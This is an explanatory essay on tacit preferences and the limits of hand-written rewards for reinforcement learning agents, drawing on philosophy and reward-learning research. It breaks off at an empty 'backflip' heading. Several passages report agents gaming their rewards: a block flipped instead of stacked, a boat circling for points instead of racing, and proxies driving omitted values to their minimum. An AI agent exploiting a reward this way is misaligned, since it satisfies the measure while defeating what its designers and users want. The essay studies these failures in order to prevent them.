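# Tacit human preferences and the limits of hand-written rewards for AI agents

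## Rewards, preferences and what it means for a preference to be tacit

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it does more of whatever earned high rewards. Somebody has to decide what earns a high reward. This is easy in chess, where the rules determine who has won, but hard for most of what people want from a machine in a home or an office. Part of the difficulty is that people can often recognize a good result without being able to say fully what makes it good. Philosophers and sociologists call this kind of knowledge tacit, and researchers disagree about how far it limits the rewards that people can write.

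### Training an agent on a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. At each moment, the robot receives an observation from its sensors and takes an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is its way of choosing actions. The reward function assigns a number to what the robot did. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

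The formal version is short. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a policy π gives a probability for each action in each state of the world, and a reward function r turns a state, an action and the state that follows into a single number. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The owner's wishes affect this sum only through r. If the owner cares about something that doesn't affect r, training doesn't push the policy to respect it.

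One way to supply r is to write it down. The owner, or an engineer acting for the owner, might give the robot a point for every object that leaves the table and subtract a point for every ten seconds it takes. The object count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the clean table the owner wants. A robot that sweeps everything onto the floor scores very well. The engineer can add a penalty for breakages, then one for throwing away the half-finished crossword, and so on. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a simple reward for the table would often produce behaviour that scores highly without satisfying anyone.

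The other way is to infer r from people. A program can watch the owner clear the table and work out which reward would explain what she did, or it can show her two clips of the robot, ask which is better, and fit a reward to her answers. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) covers both writing and inferring rewards. Its coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. In a study with reinforcement learning practitioners, those who had this measure available while setting reward weights produced better rewards and found the work less taxing. Tuning by hand was still laborious, and the researchers went on to train reward models directly on human preferences.

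A serious problem with hand-written rewards is that an agent's owner could not name every consideration that matters, even with a year to do it. A milder problem is that the rewards are laborious to write, since even someone who could name every consideration might need a long time to get the weights right.

### Knowing more than one can tell

That complaint goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his best-known remark, from a book of the 1960s, that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example was that people can recognise an acquaintance's face among thousands of strangers, yet any description they give would fit many of those strangers too. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, described how the British police tried to deal with this problem. They kept a file of 550 facial characteristics, and a witness picked out the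 eyes, lips and chin closest to what he remembered. The police used the composite picture as one clue among others. Even a real photograph was not always enough for recognition. When investigators showed the spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, Fuchs hesitated, and he recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A person sees a face as a whole by relying on its features without attending to them, and people mostly cannot report what they rely on in this way. Attending to the details instead can spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at their subjects and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when one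 of those syllables appeared, but they answered wrongly when asked which syllables these were.

A tacit preference has the same two features. It shows reliably in what a person chooses, and the person's description of it doesn't fully explain those choices. The owner can look at ten tidied tables and pick the three she likes within seconds, but a stranger following her stated rule would pick a different three.

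*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that "cannot tell" in Polanyi's remark might mean "cannot tell at the moment" or "can never tell". Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that a skilled performer carries out but cannot describe. The difference matters a lot to anyone designing a reward, because if the owner merely cannot tell yet, better interviews or a researcher taking notes may be enough.

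The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. For example, a person knows that Turin is in Italy, and knows how to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes his most famous argument for the distinction. Suppose that doing anything intelligently required a person to consider some truth first. People can consider a truth well or badly, so doing that intelligently would require considering another truth first, and so on without end, and nobody would ever begin. Ryle added that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever.

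His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to swim is just knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They answer the regress argument by denying that people must contemplate a fact to use it. Drivers, for example, brake for a red light without reciting anything to themselves. A harder case for them is someone who watches a swimmer from the poolside and correctly believes "that is a way I could swim", but would drown if they got in. Many intellectualists reply that someone who can swim grasps the same fact in a distinctively practical way, but critics find this notion obscure.

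People also know how to judge a table, so the dispute carries over to preferences, but a reward designer can leave it unsettled. Even if the intellectualists are right, the owner may know a fact that she can express only by pointing and saying "*that* is how it should look." An engineer cannot write pointing into a formula, but a collection of examples consists almost entirely of it.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

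In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins writes that Polanyi made the subject more mysterious than necessary. Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, according to the obstacle to writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, either because someone is keeping it secret or because someone doesn't realize that another person needs to be told. Collins's example is a gas laser that British laboratories tried to copy in the 1970s. Collins and Thorne (2026) recount in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a capacitor the size of a car battery on the bench, and their lasers failed. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode to keep the connecting lead short. A long lead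 has too much inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current. Builders could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked, and physicists later understood the reason and wrote it down.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like that of a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how. Polanyi gave a formula for balancing: a rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human can ride by calculating this, though Collins remarks that a robot with faster reactions might.

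Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living or working in one. Of Collins's examples, the master baker is the closest to a reward. He argues that machines can do much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In another case, he sent a few gravitational-wave specialists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them granted that the paper was professionally done, but none of them meant to pursue it. They said they had never heard of the journal or the author, and that the journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle. Collins and Thorne note that someone could turn that last reason into an index of self-citation, but nobody would know where to set the cut-off, and they admit that their own paper cites Collins a great deal.

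According to Collins, relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be put into words, though the words for somatic knowledge will probably come from a scientist rather than the cyclist. He thinks collective knowledge cannot be put into words "as far as we can foresee", but allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow.

Both halves of this verdict have critics. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has shifted from what a person knows to the task itself, since a cyclist's knowledge is no less tacit because a robot can ride by formula. This seems right about knowledge, but Collins's question is the useful one for rewards, because a reward needs a correct rule from somebody, whether or not that rule was ever in the head of the person whose preference it describes. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes the collective category, arguing that Collins's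 evidence concerns people interacting and does not establish that a group as such knows anything. If so, the baker's standard is held by individual bakers who learned it from one another, and there is less reason to think it cannot be described.

A machine may be able to learn a standard that no one can write down. The expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s relied on programmers who interviewed specialists and coded their answers as rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, argues that neural networks come much closer to how people join a community, because they absorb its language and can pick up new rules without a programmer. But Collins and Thorne add that experts form their newest judgements in conversations within small closed groups, which language models do not have access to. They expect the technology to be able to handle such conversations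 if given access.

### What looks tacit and is not

A reward can miss what people want for reasons that have nothing to do with tacitness. Four of them come up constantly.

A preference may go unstated because nobody asked about it. The owner showed the robot how to stack plates and never thought to mention the lit candle. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Asking Smarter Questions* that people can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching covers some features of a task better than others. Their robot asks about the features still in doubt and tells the person what each question is about. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the reward that the robot recovered. A preference that one good question can bring out was merely unspoken,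 as is much of what Collins calls relational knowledge.

A person may not have formed a preference yet. An owner who has never had a robot may have no view on whether it should clear plates while the guests are still talking, so her early choices are experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that methods of inferring a reward, even those that allow for human error, have assumed that the person's way of acting stays fixed, and it drops that assumption. Settled preferences also change, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as drifting constantly with experience.

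People are also inconsistent. The same book cites research showing that the visual display of a set of options influences which one people prefer. Some inconsistencies are simply mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues allowed for by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten. But if the owner prefers table A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce her choices, because A would need a higher reward than itself. Such choices may have no underlying pattern, unlike a tacit preference, which has one that she cannot describe.

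Finally, people disagree. One member of the household wants a bare table and another wants the newspaper left where it was, and both can say so. When their choices are pooled, they look like one person's inconsistent preferences. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, developed a way to keep a learned reward stable on such mixed data, but a stable reward does not determine whose preference the agent should follow. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, separate disagreement from tacit preference in principle. They divide a preference into what a program can check, what written criteria capture, what a model trained on the choices can predict beyond that, and a remainder of noise and personal taste.

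These cases are easy to mix up from the outside. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sensibly recommends caution or human review wherever the variance of a learned reward is large, but the variance alone is not enough to tell why it is large. It helps to ask the person what they prefer and to collect more of their choices. If the preference is tacit, the person's answer will not reproduce their choices, but their next choice will become easier to predict as more are collected.

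### Recognising and stating

A person recognises a good result by telling it apart from a worse one when they can see both. An articulable criterion is a stated standard for what makes a result good, which someone else, or a model, can apply to results that the person who stated it has never seen. Recognising a good result is much easier than stating such a criterion. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want and may be unable to demonstrate it. About an hour of human judgements was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, though the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for it.

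Some preferences can be named but not fully described. When Spangher and colleagues asked annotators what distinguished texts that people liked more than written criteria would predict, the annotators pointed to clear writing, a twist, or novelty, but often struggled to describe these qualities further. Whether a name is enough depends on who receives it. Polanyi observed that every definition of a thing in the world eventually relies on pointing at instances, and leaves a gap that the listener has to close by an intelligent effort. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a reward for cleaning a table would have to be a function of the robot's sensors. A program that reads joint angles cannot use a description like "tidy, but lived in", though a housekeeper could, and perhaps a language model could too. Spangher and colleagues accordingly treat articulability as relative to the judge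 who applies the words.

People can also state a preference fluently and be wrong about it. The owner may say she cares about crumbs when her choices actually depend on how the chairs are arranged.

So the dispute over hand-written rewards depends on three questions that evidence can address. Can experts state the criteria they judge by? How well do those criteria predict the experts' actual choices, compared with a model that learns from the choices alone? And when an agent is trained hard to get a high score, which rewards, the written or the learned, still go up only when the work gets better?

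## Why hand-written rewards fail when preferences are tacit

The argument against writing rewards by hand has four steps. Training pushes an agent towards whatever its reward scores highly. A designer can put into the reward only what they can state. People cannot state some of what they want, so the reward leaves it out. An agent that is good enough at raising its score will then sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out, whenever doing so raises the score even slightly. If these steps are right, a hand-written reward for a task with tacit preferences does more harm as agents become more capable.

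The claim about training is the most secure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an agent that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block is fairly difficult, and the agent instead flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. The training algorithm had worked correctly. How far the claim holds, though, depends on the algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and produce behavior closer to what the designer meant, while a very good one finds the loophole. A reward can therefore look adequate while the agent is mediocre.

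### Driving well

A well-known example of people being unable to write down what they want comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It lists what a driver weighs on a highway: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could "confidently specify a specific reward function for the task of 'driving well'". They added that engineers in practice tweaked such rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right, and that conversations with people in industry had convinced them that this was a serious obstacle to using reinforcement learning.

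They easily listed the factors a driver balances, but they could not supply the weights, which set exactly how much speed a driver gives up for distance, or how much distance for a steady lane. Their method, which learns from an expert's demonstrations, therefore took the list as known and treated only the weights as unknown.

They conceded in a footnote that the reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness". But no program could compute happiness from a car's position and speed. As with the tidy table, a designer has to state the preference in terms the program can use.

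Abbeel and Ng did not test their remark by writing a reward and counting how often it disagreed with their own choices. But eighteen years later, in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) used the same example of a self-driving car whose trade-offs people can demonstrate but find difficult to specify.

Suppose a designer scores each car trip as the minutes it saves, minus 10 for every hard braking. Trip A saves 6 minutes and passes a cyclist at 0.4 m. Trip B saves 4 minutes and passes the cyclist at 1.5 m. Neither car brakes hard, so A scores 6 and B scores 4. Training therefore favours A, even though the driver prefers B.

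The designer could fix this by adding w points for every metre of passing distance. A then scores 6 + 0.4w and B scores 4 + 1.5w, so B wins when w is above about 1.8. This part of the driver's preference isn't tacit, because she could have said "leave cyclists room" if the designer had asked. But her choice of B shows only that w is more than 1.8, and she probably can't say whether it is 2 or 20. The new term also wrongly rewards every extra metre equally. With w at 2, a car earns 4 more points for passing at 3.5 m than at 1.5 m, as much as for saving four minutes, even though on a narrow road those extra two metres are in the oncoming lane.

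The designer can cap the reward for distance from the cyclist at 1.5 m. But the driver accepts less than that at walking pace in a traffic jam, and wants more in the rain at 80 km/h or when the cyclist is a child who keeps looking over her shoulder. The driver makes each of these judgements easily, but when the designer asks for the rule, she says it depends. The tacit part of her preference is whatever the caps and exceptions leave out. We can't tell from this example whether that is most of what she cares about or hardly any of it.

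In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to write three terms of a driving reward with some care. They first measured progress as the fraction of the route covered. On that measure, a car that always stops exactly halfway does as well on average as a car that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would much rather ride in the second car. Obeying the law was harder to score because fines, hours in court and time in prison come in different units. Passenger experience was hardest, since a driver who brakes later than the passenger would like causes a moment of fear even when the car was never in danger. The researchers were confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but they considered the concept underdefined and left open what a designer should measure.

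They were more hopeful about the weights. If every outcome had a price, a designer could add up the prices without choosing weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. They suggested finding others by estimating what people would pay. That may well work, but the weights would then come from studying people rather than from a designer stating them.

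### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the last step of the argument, in which the agent sacrifices whatever the reward omits. In the paper's model, a person's utility U is a continuous function that rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends only on J of the attributes, where J < L, and rises with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually maximizes the proxy.

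Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, with 5 units of each attribute. The system keeps going because the proxy can still rise. If diversity and well-being can fall to zero, it ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.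 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility ended below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

The first proof shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not have been final.

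Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is harmless if the person is still comfortable there. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it does harm. It assumes that for every utility level u, however low, the possible states in which the person has at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u and every incomplete proxy, utility ends at u or below, provided that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Without compactness, the robot can reach the maximum of some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

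The proof builds on the same trade. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy. The resulting state is possible and scores higher, so it cannot be acceptable. A robot that keeps raising its proxy score must therefore eventually leave the set of acceptable states. When the set is compact, the usual reason is diminishing returns. The theorem applies if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it takes, and two other technical conditions hold.

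The model only partly fits the cyclist example. Passing distance has a terrible lower limit, since at zero the car hits her, and on a narrow road it competes with speed. On a wide, empty road the two don't compete, so a reward that ignores passing distance does no harm there. The model excludes such cases because it assumes that every attribute always draws on the same limited resources. It also excludes omitted attributes that improve along with the proxy, as passenger comfort might improve along with fuel economy. The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, whereas in the recommendation example the early stages did the person good.

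A larger gap is that the theorem concerns missing attributes, while Abbeel and Ng had trouble choosing weights. A reward that includes every attribute but weights them poorly can go badly wrong, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

The theorem also applies regardless of why an attribute is missing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares rewards to employment contracts, which are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything, drafting is costly, some terms are too expensive to enforce, and the parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose. The paper concludes that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible and that researchers should design systems with the expectation that rewards will be incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also draws a parallel with economic models in which an agent pursues what the principal can measure at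 the expense of what the principal wants. This strengthens the case against relying on a hand-written reward, but tacit preferences are only one of several reasons such a reward can be incomplete.

### The record of published rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail, mostly through correspondence. For nine of these, they could calculate the reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for one in which it stays parked. In seven of the nine, the trip with the crash received a higher reward than staying parked.

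The other two passed this check but failed a stricter one, which asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p · G(arrives) + (1 − p) · G(crashes)

If a reward function gives a car 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for crashing, driving and staying parked break even when the car crashes on half its trips. A car that crashes on four trips out of ten still outscores one that never moves. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for nine reward functions and converted it into kilometres per collision. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still outscore a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply.

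Anyone can say that a crash is worse than a parked car, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain these failures. They arose partly because designers used the rewards both to define good driving and to help the car learn it. If the penalty for collisions is heavy, a car that drives badly at first may learn never to move, while a light penalty lets it gather experience. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In addition, 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Much of what these designers specified was therefore how to drive, although they wanted a good trip. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One research group acknowledged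 that its racing cars never found the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

In a study reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) told participants exactly what the agent should achieve, so tacit preferences could play no part. The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for it to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. Thirty people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

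Participants could have used a correct reward from the start, giving the agent 1 for every step on which it is fed and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of them added further incentives, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the intended one in at least some layouts of the grid. Of the rewards, 83% were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

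Booth and colleagues traced most of these errors to participants ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a number to match, forgetting that the agent adds the numbers up over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being hungry and thirsty. The order looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to drink indefinitely, because the agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, whereas walking to the food risks thirst at −1 a step.

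Most of the participants were students and the task was a toy, so 53% is a poor estimate of how often professional engineers make this mistake. Still, people with an explicit goal and only four numbers to choose got it wrong about half the time, which weakens the case for treating bad hand-written rewards as evidence of tacit preferences.

### Oversight and tacitness

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

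The boat is poor evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what people want from an agent, though the conclusion may be true. The designers could easily have said "finish the race", and a program can check whether a boat has crossed a line. Instead, they used a score that somebody else had written for another purpose. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, even use games as their examples of tasks for which a designer can write down an appropriate reward, in contrast to complex real-world tasks.

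Trying to fix a faulty reward reveals more about the cause of a failure than the failure itself does. If the designer has overlooked something, she can watch one clip, name what is missing and add it, and the fault disappears. Krakovna and colleagues supply the missing conditions for the Lego blocks in one sentence, which requires the red block's top face to also be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. If the preference is tacit, the designer sees the fault just as quickly and adds a term, but the reward still doesn't match her choices in cases she has not yet patched. By this standard, the boat, the Lego block and the rewards that favoured a crash all look like oversights or compromises. The late braking and the cyclist are better candidates for tacit preferences, though Knox and colleagues' careful attempt to write them down runs to only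 a few paragraphs, which is weak evidence that nobody could.

A hand-written reward can also fail when the designer knows exactly what she wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the present step and not on what came before, can express certain preferences. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of two rooms, and the designer is equally happy with every policy except the one that takes the second action in both. For the three acceptable policies to be equally good and the best available, both actions must be equally good in each room, which makes the unacceptable policy equally good too. A Markov reward can therefore rank the three above the fourth only if it does not rank the three equally. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for checking whether a suitable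 reward exists.

### Revising the reward until it works

Practitioners can reasonably object that hardly anybody writes a reward once and leaves it unchanged. A designer watches what the agent does, sees what is wrong, changes the reward and trains again. She only has to recognise a bad result, which people do well, and name one fault at a time, so she never has to state her whole preference in advance. All eight of the driving groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way, as had 92% of the 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed. The method also works to some extent. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspected that designers had already caught them through trial and error.

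A designer sees how a reward performs with a particular algorithm, and may tune the reward to that algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the hungry agent under different settings. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings of the rewards was 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order. In the study with people, 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed had tried and abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. One of them gave up a reward that scored 138,092 for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

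Revision can also fail because every version of the reward is bad. *Reward function design: a starter pack* grants that an ideal reward may have settings that can only be found by trial and error, much as people differ in the strength of their innate drives. But adjusting the settings cannot help if all the available rewards are bad, and the essay compares such a set of options to "a 100-dimensional snake pit". No weighting of minutes and hard braking will make the car give the cyclist more room, except by accident.

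In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the proxy guarantees nothing in the worst case. The robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the only safe course is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume a robot that wastes nothing and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The designer fills the proxy with the attributes that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, and replaces the list before the world has changed much. Utility then rises steadily until the most important omitted attribute matters as much as those on the list. If the robot can also keep every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable sequence of proxies leads to the best possible state.

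This answers the theorem, but it assumes a designer who can name any attribute, though not all at once. If she can never name an attribute, it stays out of the proxy, and the robot may reduce it in every round. She can still see that things have got worse and switch the robot off.

Another remedy is to train the agent on the proxy while keeping it close to some reference behaviour. Laidlaw (2025) proposes this in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* and reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic settings. If the reference is ordinary human driving, which reflects the preference the designer could not write down, the car will tend to leave cyclists room even though the reward has no term for them.

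*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the most direct recent follow-up to the study by Booth and colleagues, reports a similar result. In it, 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could watch 15 pairs of clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and see how their own weights scored each clip. Six also saw the alignment coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, although both figures are very uncertain with groups this small. Guided by the comparisons, participants changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it. The researchers assumed that the eight given features were enough to describe a good landing, so their result concerns weights that are hard to find and leaves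 open what to do about a feature that nobody can name.

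## Learning the reward from behaviour and comparisons

Someone who cannot write down what makes driving good may still drive well, and can usually tell which of two trips she liked better. Reward learning uses these abilities to infer the reward from what people do or choose. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, because this is much easier than stating the reward function. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) similarly describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

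If people's preferences are tacit, hand-written rewards fail because someone has to state those preferences. Learning the reward from behaviour and comparisons removes that step, but the designer still has to supply an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. This problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, reverses the usual task of finding the best policy for a given reward. It starts with a policy, or a record of someone following one, and the task is to find a reward that would make that policy the best. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing one. Two require the entire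 policy, while the third needs only a limited number of recorded runs.

Any observed policy is optimal under many different rewards, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore chose a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Copying the expert would be simpler than learning a reward. Abbeel and Ng objected that traffic is different on every trip, so a car can't just repeat the expert's movements. It could instead learn which action the expert takes in each situation, but one mistake may put the car in a situation the expert never demonstrated, where it is likely to make another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the bound on the loss from this kind of copying grows with the square of the task's length. A reward would still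 give the car something to aim for in situations the expert never met.

### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng called their version apprenticeship learning. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers describing the state s, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something, and w holds the unknown weights. For any policy π, the program can calculate how much of each feature the policy accumulates, with later steps counting for less:

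μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of the policy is then w · μ(π). If two policies have the same μ, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. The program therefore doesn't need to discover the expert's weights. It only needs a policy whose μ is close to the expert's, and it finds one as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's μ from the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
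2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a small tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on the reward with those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

If every policy so far follows other cars too closely and the expert doesn't, step 2 puts a large weight on distance, and step 4 produces a policy that keeps its distance. When the loop stops, no weights of the permitted size let the expert outscore every policy by more than ε. The expert's true weights are among these, so at least one policy scores at most ε below the expert under them. The designer can choose a policy by watching how each one drives, or the program can mix the policies to match the expert's μ. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee this result depends on the number of features, not the number of possible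 states.

To test the program, one of the researchers drove a simulated car on a motorway for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The program recognisably imitated all five. In the nice style, both the researcher and the learned policy spent about 60% of the time in the right lane and had practically no collisions.

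In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, crashing into those ahead. The learned policy's reward weights were 0.81 for being in the middle lane and 0.009 for a collision, so crashing slightly increased the fitted reward, although the driver hadn't been trying to crash. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only how well the policy performs, and they said that the method may not recover the expert's reward.

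### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Demonstrations need someone who can do the task. Nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an inhuman body should move, so Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. They turned the answers into a reward with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

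P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the total reward of clip A. The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two clips' totals. She chooses A half the time if the totals are equal, 73% of the time if A's total is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2.

Training the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities fit people's answers. The quantity to minimise is

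loss = −Σ log P(the clip the person chose)

where the sum covers all the comparisons. A model that gave the chosen clip a probability of 88% adds only 0.13 to the loss, whereas one that gave it 12% adds 2.1. If a person calls two clips equally good, half of the answer counts towards each, and pairs she can't compare are left out.

In the driving example, trip A scores 6 + 0.4w and trip B scores 4 + 1.5w, where w is the value of a metre of clearance from the cyclist. A single choice of B shows only that w is above about 1.8. Suppose instead that people choose B 88% of the time. The difference in reward is then about 2:

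(4 + 1.5w) − (6 + 0.4w) = 2

This gives w ≈ 3.6, so a metre of clearance is worth about 3.6 minutes. The calculation assumes that a minute is worth 1 point, which the designer can check with pairs of trips that differ only by a minute. If the assumption is right, people should choose the quicker trip about 73% of the time. None of them had to say how many minutes a metre of clearance was worth, and probably none of them could have.

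However, the formula treats how often people choose an option as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. If 88% of people always chose B and the other 12% always chose A, the answer would still be 3.6 minutes, even though that figure might not match any one person's preferences.

Christiano and colleagues used a neural network that worked directly from the agent's observations and actions, without hand-chosen features, so they were not limited to a single weight for each feature. Such a network can learn that clearance matters more in the rain, provided people have compared trips in the rain.

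### The backflip

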